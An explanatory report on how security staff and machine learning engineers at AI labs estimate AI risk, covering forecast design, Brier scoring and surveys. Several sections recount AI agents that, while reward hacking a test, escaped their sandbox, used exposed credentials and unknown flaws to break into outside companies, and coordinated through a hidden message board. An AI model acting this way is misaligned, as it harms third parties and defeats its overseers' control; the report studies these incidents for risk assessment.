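# Why security staff and machine learning engineers disagree about AI risk, and how AI labs can combine their estimates

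## Who judges AI risk inside a lab, and what they are asked to estimate

Risk assessment at an AI lab means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm. AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. The people who make these estimates come from different professions, and two of them can put the chance of a bad failure in the same system at 1 in 500 and 1 in 5. The lab then has to decide, given both estimates, whether to run a test, release a model or stop training it.

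Few studies have directly compared how security staff and machine learning engineers (ML engineers) judge AI risk. Many people assume that security staff worry more, but the evidence for or against this comes mostly from surveys that group people in other ways and from older fields such as toxicology and spaceflight. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from people interpreting the same question differently.

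### The three groups

Security staff protect a lab's systems and respond to intrusions by people or AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools). Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response*, an undated job advertisement, describes a job that involves watching for threats, investigating incidents that range from outside attacks to insider threats, writing the rules that trigger alarms, and taking regular turns on call. Another Anthropic security vacancy involves analysing activity records from computers, cloud services and login systems, samples of malware, the infrastructure behind phishing campaigns, and intelligence from governments and trusted peers. The same employee contributes to the lab's threat models, which are stated accounts of who or what might cause harm, by what means and with what resources. Most of the evidence security staff see is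 of attempted intrusions, and when one succeeds, they have to explain why nobody noticed.

ML engineers build, train or evaluate machine learning models. They set up training runs, write the tasks and the automatic graders that mark them, and fix what breaks. Their evidence is scores, error logs and charts of progress. Managers tend to hold them responsible for late models, failed runs and evaluations that understate what a model can do. Understating a model's capabilities matters for safety. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed seven companies that intend to draw out a model's full capabilities when they test it.

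Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides their evidence into fixed sets of test situations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Each has limits; for instance, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Much of the job is reading what models did and their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. An alignment researcher can fail by missing a bad tendency that shows up after release or by halting an expensive training run over a harmless quirk.

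People in different roles at a lab can interpret the same fact differently. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before July 2026, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models. An ML engineer would naturally read that as a fault in the test or a limit of the models. An alignment researcher might wonder what a very persistent agent does when no permitted method works, and security staff might have no reason to see the figure at all. The figure turned out to matter to all of them. In July, agents taking the test broke out of it and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another along the way were among those 198.

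The boundaries between the groups are loose. In another undated advertisement, *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, Anthropic seeks engineers to build systems that detect unwanted model behaviour and prevent misuse. The title is an engineering one, but the purpose is close to both alignment and security. The Detection & Response post is open to people with three years of software engineering experience, for whom security experience is only "a plus". Titles also vary between labs, and OpenAI counts "safety" and "post-training" (the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour) as separate teams. Any survey that sorts people by job title will misclassify some of them.

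### Safety, security and agents that attack on their own

Engineers in many industries separate safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI, based on whether harm is intended. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks.

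They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Random noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to detect changes. An attacker could alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against deliberate tampering. Protecting against accidents and protecting against attackers require different tools, which people learn in different careers. However, Lin and colleagues point out that many writers use "AI safety" as an umbrella term that includes malicious use.

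An agent that attacks computer systems on its own does not fit this scheme. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for testing a model, with certain safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Its agents reached the public internet on 8 July through an internal service that supplied software packages, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July. They did this without being told to, because they were looking for the answers to the test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

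This was a safety failure by the intent-based definition, because nobody meant any harm and the system pursued its task in the wrong way. Yet the agents used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws to keep widening their access, which is the kind of behaviour security staff look for. In the example of Alice's message, the agents were like noise that could recompute the checksum. In its technical report, OpenAI drew separate lessons for security and for alignment from the same incident, and conceded that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

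OpenAI's case was not the only one. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that AI systems it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without being detected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026). Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. Their security diagnosis is compatible with an alignment one, because a tighter sandbox might have contained agents that would not have tried to leave if they had been better aligned.

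Because these events are both security incidents and misaligned behaviour, they cause practical problems when one group knows about them and another has the authority to act. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders of the security response that began on 5 July did not know that the message board existed. The choice of term also affects estimates. Someone who hears "security incident" may think only of outside attackers and leave out the lab's own models, while someone who hears "misaligned behaviour" may count every harmless instance of cheating on a test. Their probabilities would differ even if they agreed about every fact.

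### What makes a probability of failure a definite question

A probability of failure means little unless the person estimating it knows the event, the period, the safeguards in place and the scale of use. The events at OpenAI show how much the estimate depends on each of these.

A good question first needs to define the event precisely. Suppose that in early May someone had estimated the chance that "the agents escape" by the end of June. If escaping meant getting unauthorised access to the internet through the package service, it happened on 26 May. If it meant running commands on Hugging Face's production servers, it happened on 11 July, after the period had ended. The question should also name a person who will settle it and a date for doing so well after the period ends. A reviewer at OpenAI who settled it on 14 July would have recorded that nothing had happened at Hugging Face, because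 OpenAI connected its agents to that intrusion only on 20 July.

Safeguards can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. Two colleagues could therefore differ by a factor of a hundred just because one pictured the product and the other the bare model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI takes safeguards into account when it assesses the likelihood of harm in deployment. An estimate made that way would not apply to a test that runs with safeguards off.

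An event that is unlikely in one run of an agent can become likely over many runs. If each run has an independent probability p of causing the event, the probability of at least one event in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 1% over a hundred runs and about 63% over ten thousand. An ML engineer thinking of a single run and a security engineer thinking of a whole quarter can therefore give very different estimates and both be right. The assumption of independence can also fail. OpenAI's agents left each other notes about what had worked, so one agent's discovery raised the next agent's chances. Testing each agent in isolation would have missed this effect.

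With these parts filled in, "Is this model safe?" might become:

> If employees use this model for about 10,000 coding runs between 1 January and 31 March 2027, with network blocking and chain-of-thought monitoring on throughout, what is the probability that an agent running the model gains unauthorised access to any system outside its sandbox during that period?

The incident review team would settle the answer from the logs on 30 June, and would void the question if the lab cancelled the project or changed the safeguards. The new question is much narrower than the old one, but the team would be able to answer it with a clear yes or no. It does not cover a user who asks the model for help with a weapon, so a lab would need other questions for that.

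### Scoring the answers

Once a person has answered many such questions, the lab can check their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. A person can be well calibrated and still not help the lab identify dangerous test runs. For example, if one in fifty runs goes wrong, someone who says 2% for every run is perfectly calibrated.

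The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also rewards telling the cases apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Say a security engineer gives 20% and an ML engineer 2%, and the event happens:

(0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 for the security engineer, and (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 for the ML engineer.

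If it had not happened, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.0004. The formula also gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Exaggerating a danger or playing it down therefore makes the expected score worse.

A single question is little evidence of who estimates better. If both people give the same estimates on fifty similar questions and one event occurs, the security engineer's average score is 0.052 and the ML engineer's is 0.020, so the ML engineer's lower estimate begins to look better. If ten events occur, the order reverses. Labs can gather such a record only for fairly frequent events, such as blocked attempts to leave a sandbox. The score cannot show whether someone who forecasts those events well also forecasts catastrophes well.

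### The decisions that need a number

Labs need these estimates at several points in a model's life. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve companies' policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies change quickly. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026.

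Of the decisions a lab makes about AI risk, running a risky test is the one with the weakest safeguards, often because the lab has weakened them on purpose. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents at OpenAI reached the internet by their new route, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Such advice depends on an estimate of what will happen next, even if nobody writes it down.

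A lab's employees sometimes start using a model internally well before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies risk assessment to models the company releases and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. An estimate for one stage is a poor guide to another because the users, the safeguards and the number of runs all change.

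When a lab releases a model to the public, the adversaries include some of its customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. For a public release, the lab has to estimate how often people will get past the safeguards, as well as what the model does unprompted.

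Labs also need to estimate the risk of further training, because a model can do damage before anyone has decided to use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in such training for its latest models intended for deployment and said its largest planned run remained on hold.

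Labs differ in who has the final say over these decisions, and sometimes there is no time for a careful estimate. When monitoring at OpenAI flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

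## What surveys of AI professionals show about role and risk estimates

No published study appears to have asked security staff and ML engineers at AI labs the same question about risk. Part of the reason is how researchers recruit participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a later round with the same kind of sample. Security staff have little reason to publish at machine learning conferences, so these samples will mostly miss them. Whatever its size, a survey can compare the two professions only if it includes both and reports their answers separately. This also applies to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), which consulted 272 experts.

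Researchers have instead compared AI safety researchers with industry engineers, and company employees with academics. They have also surveyed national security practitioners, but without a comparison group.

### Safety researchers and industry engineers

The clearest difference by role comes from a small survey in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge.

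Respondents described themselves as academic researchers, industry engineers or researchers, or AI safety researchers or professionals. The safety group is closest to alignment researchers, and there was no category for security staff. The survey is therefore evidence about how alignment researchers differ from ML engineers, and it applies only by analogy to how security staff differ from them.

Field asked how strongly people agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average answers. Its last column shows the industry average minus the safety researchers' average, with a rough 95% interval that is not in the paper but can be calculated from its published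 figures.

| Statement | Safety | Academic | Industry | Industry minus safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.1 (−0.2 to 2.3) |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | −1.1 (−2.2 to 0.1) |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | −1.3 (−2.4 to −0.1) |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.9 (−0.1 to 2.0) |
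| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 2.0 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.4 (0.1 to 2.7) |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | −0.4 (−1.4 to 0.6) |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | −0.3 (−1.4 to 0.9) |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | −1.0 (−2.1 to 0.1) |

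The intervals are wide because the groups were small. Field did not print the group sizes beside the averages, but they can be estimated by arithmetic. Every average in the safety column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 3.71 is 26/7), and every industry average is a whole number of fourteenths (3.57 is 50/14 and 3.36 is 47/14). That fits about 7 safety researchers and 14 people from industry, along with 55 academics. The published shares of each role don't fit 111 people either, but they do fit 86 (57 academics, 14 people from industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others). Field mentions that 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey, which probably accounts for the missing answers.

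The safety group had seven people, so one person's answer could change its average a lot. If one safety researcher had answered "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree" on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the group's average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. If one had answered three points lower on self-preservation drives, the group's average would have fallen below industry's.

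The intervals put this on a more formal footing. Field gave one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary) for each statement, covering all respondents. For "overstated" it was 1.19, so the standard error of the gap between 7 and 14 people is

1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/14) ≈ 0.55.

With samples this small, a 95% interval extends about 2.09 standard errors on each side of the gap, which gives 2.0 ± 1.15, or roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points. For self-preservation drives, the same calculation gives an interval that includes zero. Both calculations assume that answers vary equally in the two groups. They also assume that the respondents are a random sample of their professions, which is certainly wrong.

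The groups in the sample seem to differ on "overstated", though the difference could be under one point or over three. This is the only one of the nine differences that would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing nine statements at once. The others are mostly in the expected direction, with safety researchers more concerned, but seven people are too few to establish them.

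Answers about whether AI risk is "overstated" are also hard to interpret, because they depend on what respondents hear other people say about the risk. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% but keeps hearing 50% may well agree that people overstate the risk, while a safety researcher who also believes 5% but whose acquaintances dismiss the risk may strongly disagree. The published results don't include probability estimates, so we can't tell how often this happened.

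### Comparisons by field and by employer

A much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), found almost no differences between professional groups. LEAP is a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reports the first three waves. The panel had 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, economists and policy specialists.

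Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster or slower AI progress. They sorted the experts into computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, and compared every pair of groups on every forecast, making 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues considered this similar to chance. The comparisons were far from independent, because the same people answered all the questions and many of the forecasts covered different dates or percentiles of the same question. False positives would therefore tend to cluster, which makes 32 less surprising than it would be among independent comparisons, where it would be somewhat more than chance usually produces.

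LEAP's panel was almost certainly large enough to detect large differences between subgroups, although Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have less statistical power. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. A comparison of two groups of about 60 will detect a difference of half a standard deviation roughly four times in five, and will often miss a smaller one. The gap between Field's safety researchers and industry respondents on "overstated" was about 1.7 standard deviations, and a gap that large between any two LEAP groups would almost certainly have been detected.

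The experts on the panel disagreed strongly. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, differences between forecasters made up 51% of the total variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. The researchers could infer very little about a person's forecasts from their field. Agreement between groups doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier project by the same institute, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025.

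These results are compatible with Field's because the two surveys covered different topics and grouped people differently. LEAP's early waves covered progress and adoption: benchmark scores, self-driving taxis, electricity use and drug sales. Field asked mainly about danger and control. Only the safety researchers stand out in his data, and LEAP's comparison had no category for them. Both surveys found little difference where they compared similar groups. Field's academics and industry respondents differed by at most 0.43 points on any of the nine statements, and none of those gaps is distinguishable from zero.

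The choice of groups may matter more than the subject of the questions. In Field's survey, safety researchers were more inclined than industry respondents to think that existing methods can produce AGI. That is a belief about AI progress, which LEAP also asked about, so LEAP might have shown a difference too if it had included a category for safety researchers.

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. For 2050, the median expert gave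 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These figures cover the experts as a single group, so it is still unclear whether computer scientists, economists and industry professionals agree about risk as closely as they agreed about progress.

The two catastrophe figures show how disagreement about the pace of progress can lead to disagreement about risk. Two colleagues could agree on how dangerous each scenario would be, yet their overall risk estimates could differ by up to a factor of five if one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

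Researchers' views on AI risk seem to vary somewhat by type of employer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey of people who had published AI papers, conducted in June and July 2024. This University College London study is far larger than Field's, though 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But similar proportions in every sector thought that most people do not understand those risks and that computer scientists understand them best.

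The survey also invited people to write down their biggest worry about AI. Company researchers mentioned hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) more often than university researchers did. Almost no company researchers mentioned the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. These differences don't suggest that company researchers have a wholly different picture of the dangers.

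Respondents' main worries differed more by their beliefs about where AI is heading than by their employer. About 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. O'Donovan and colleagues tested a few characteristics they had chosen in advance as likely to matter, and the correlations don't show which belief came first. Still, a lab trying to predict who would give a high risk estimate might learn more from asking people about AGI than from looking at their job titles.

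### What ML practitioners and security specialists have reported

Early research on security and machine learning mostly surveyed or interviewed people who build models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022) asked 139 practitioners whether attacks on machine learning systems, such as tampering with training data, had occurred and how much such attacks worried people. It found that prior knowledge of the subject affected how practitioners perceived the threat. *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (Mink et al., 2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers. Many lacked the means to judge how exposed their systems were, and their organisations gave them little reason to prioritise defences over other goals.

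These studies date from a period when the main fear was that someone would attack a model. They are useful as history because they document ML practitioners who treated security as another department's job. Neither study included a comparable group of security staff, so they do not show that security staff would have given higher risk estimates. The practitioners worked across industry on systems much less capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

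More recent surveys have questioned security specialists and asked more about what attackers can do with AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys. Of those who responded, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Only 16%, or about 18 people, named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The respondents were officials, officers and outside experts, and the survey does not identify any of them as security staff at AI labs.

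These practitioners gave a median probability of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of them put it at 10% or more. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% gave an estimate at or above that level. But the middle half of answers on loss of control ran from 15% to 75%, so knowing that someone works in security does not help much in predicting their answer.

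Respondents were most concerned about people misusing AI, and 72% put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats to US national security. In the same ranking, 39% included vulnerabilities in AI systems and 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. Among those with relevant expertise, who rated cyber risks separately, 90% judged AI-assisted discovery and weaponisation of software flaws a high or critical risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite a February 2026 survey by Darktrace, a security company, in which 96% of more than 1,500 security leaders agreed that AI makes defenders faster. So the same profession can be alarmed about what attackers will do with AI and keen to use it, and a single question about whether AI is "risky" would not capture both attitudes.

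The practitioners answered between 30 April and 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. They had not yet read about the summer's incidents, and neither had the respondents to LEAP's ninth wave. If a lab surveyed its security staff today and found them more worried than the practitioners were, it would not know whether the difference came from their profession or from the news.

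The practitioners' 33% is for an AI system operating outside human control, a much broader event than the death of a tenth of humanity, to which LEAP's experts gave single-digit probabilities. The gap between these figures therefore doesn't show that security specialists see far more danger. Among the practitioners themselves, nearly nine in ten gave a double-digit probability to a loss of control within ten years, but only one in four gave one to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050.

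### Self-selection, wording and familiarity

A survey can show a gap between two professions because of who replies rather than because of the work they do. Suppose 30% of a lab's security staff and 30% of its ML engineers are very worried about AI. A researcher emails the engineers without an introduction, and 10% reply, regardless of how worried they are. The security staff hear about the survey from a colleague who is active in AI safety, and 30% of the very worried ones reply, compared with 10% of the rest. Among respondents, 56% of the security staff and 30% of the engineers will be very worried, even though the two professions hold the same views.

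Field's recruitment had this weakness. Most of the academics came from a list of conference authors, while most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that also funded the survey. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship are unlikely to think the risks are overstated. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and warn that their sample may overrepresent people who already see AI as an important policy issue. Their partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, whose Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

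O'Donovan and colleagues avoided recruiting through personal networks by emailing 99,516 authors chosen at random from a larger list, but few replied. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations. If people who find the subject overblown, or people who are very worried about it, tend to delete such emails, the results will be off by an unknown amount. Splitting the sample by role, as Field did, does not remove this problem when the groups have different reasons for replying.

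People also choose their own jobs. Someone who already fears an AI catastrophe is more likely to become a safety researcher, so safety researchers can give high estimates even if the job didn't cause them. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the job raised people's estimates or people with high estimates chose the job. Surveying the same people before and after they change jobs could, but none of these surveys did that.

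Question wording can have effects as large as any that researchers have attributed to respondents' roles. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. A year later, O'Donovan and colleagues asked a similar population what most worried them about AI, and 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

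O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey by Grace and colleagues may have been biased towards alarm. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the methods were. Asking for a single greatest worry has its own bias, because a danger that everybody ranked second would not appear in the results. The 3% is therefore a poor measure of how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is, although O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the attention such risks receive.

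The format of the answers also affects survey results. When O'Donovan and colleagues showed people a list of possible harms, cybercrime was among the three that respondents chose most often. When the same respondents answered in their own words, 1.2% of the answers concerned security and 0.9% fraud. Comparing that 1.2% with the 39% of national security practitioners who ranked vulnerabilities in AI systems among their top three threats doesn't show how much more security specialists care, because the practitioners picked three items from a list.

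Researchers can also misinterpret the answers to their own survey questions. Experts in LEAP's first wave predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as the average expert's probability of a world closest to the rapid scenario. But predicting how colleagues will vote is different from giving a probability. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the project, contained the same mistake, and the institute revised both texts after readers objected.

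Differences in familiarity with safety ideas could also be mistaken for differences between roles. Among Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term describes the tendency of intelligent agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew this term well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Since safety researchers know these ideas and most engineers in the sample did not, a comparison of the two roles partly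 measures familiarity with the ideas.

Field infers that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin, because people may read the research because they are already worried. Knowing a term is also different from accepting the idea behind it, since 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the term for the argument.

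As part of the survey, Field ran an experiment that randomly assigned each person one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. People then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Random assignment meant that concerned people could not choose different reading from everyone else. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and with about 22 people per text, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not test how years of reading about alignment, or of investigating intrusions, affect someone's estimates.

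Security staff and ML engineers at a lab would differ in this sort of knowledge, so a survey comparing them would need to measure knowledge separately from job title. Otherwise, a lab might reassign people or discount a whole team's estimates when it only needed to show everyone the same incident reports.

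## Evidence from toxicology, nuclear waste and spaceflight

In older fields, researchers have asked experts with different employers, disciplines or ranks about the same hazard. Toxicologists in industry were less likely than other toxicologists to believe that chemicals that cause cancer in animals also cause it in people. Biologists saw more danger in nuclear waste than physicists did, and NASA's managers thought the space shuttle was about a thousand times safer than NASA's engineers did. None of these people worked on AI, so the results apply to AI labs only by analogy.

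### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

Toxicologists can rarely test directly whether a chemical gives people cancer, so they test it on rats and mice and judge what the results mean for humans. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public about such judgments. The main samples were 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, according to a shorter version of the article by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated part of the survey in Canada for *Intuitive Toxicology II*. In March 1993 they wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, and 150 replied.

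Both surveys included the statement that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the percentage of toxicologists who agreed.

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

The Canadian gap was about half the size of the American one, and the groups were small. The percentages fit 38 people in industry, 60 in universities and 39 in government. The standard error of the gap between industry and universities is then

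√(0.421 × 0.579/38 + 0.583 × 0.417/60) ≈ 0.10,

which gives a gap of 16 points with a 95% interval from about −4 to 36. On its own, the Canadian survey can't rule out chance. But Slovic and colleagues were checking a pattern that Kraus and colleagues had already reported, and the gap went the same way. Together the two surveys are fairly good evidence that toxicologists' answers to this question vary with their employer.

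The same toxicologists also rated a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. Their answers hardly varied by employer. In Canada, 68% of toxicologists in industry agreed, as did 68% in government and 72% in universities. In the United States, those in industry were if anything more confident in animal tests than the others, and were more sceptical only when the test found cancer.

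Differences in experience and gender could explain part of this gap, although it looks like people demanding stronger evidence when the conclusion would hurt their employer. The term "affiliation bias", which Neil and colleagues used for it, is therefore premature. Slovic and colleagues found that toxicologists in industry had more experience of working with humans and testing products, while academics did more laboratory research and less risk assessment. A toxicologist who has seen chemicals appear harmless in people despite worrying results in rats could reasonably discount the next such result. Women in the Canadian sample also tended to rate hazards as more serious than men did, so a difference in the proportion of women could account for some of the gap. Slovic and colleagues concluded that more research was needed to identify the causes.

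A toxicologist's employer is also a weak predictor of their views. Someone who guessed that every Canadian academic agreed with the statement about cancer, and that everyone in industry disagreed, would have been right about 58% of the time.

If these results carry over to AI, they suggest a gap between a lab's staff and outsiders, such as academics or government evaluators, more than a gap between the lab's ML engineers and its security staff, who have the same employer.

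### Biologists, physicists and engineers on nuclear waste

In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) looked at discipline and employer separately, using the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers. The respondents appear to be the same randomly selected members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico that Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues had described two years earlier in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. The response rates in the two states were 67% and 75%, compared with about 10% in Field's survey of AI professionals, so self-selection is much less of a worry.

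The questionnaire covered four stages: producing nuclear energy, storing the waste temporarily, transporting it and storing it permanently. People rated the risk of each from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk). The scientists disagreed among themselves about permanent storage, with 25% choosing "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk" and 43% choosing "slight risk" or "no risk".

Barke and Jenkins-Smith report that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, objected strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented, and wanted stricter environmental management. Even after accounting for field, scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk than business consultants and those at federal organisations or private research laboratories.

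These differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, but in a sample this large a small difference can be significant. Answers about permanent storage had a standard deviation of about 1.0, so if the sample had split into 300 life scientists and 700 others, a gap of only 0.14 points on the five-point scale would have been significant. The scientists as a whole differed from the general public by 0.9 points on the same question. The significance test shows that discipline and employer had some connection with perceived risk, but not that a biologist and a physicist would usually make different decisions.

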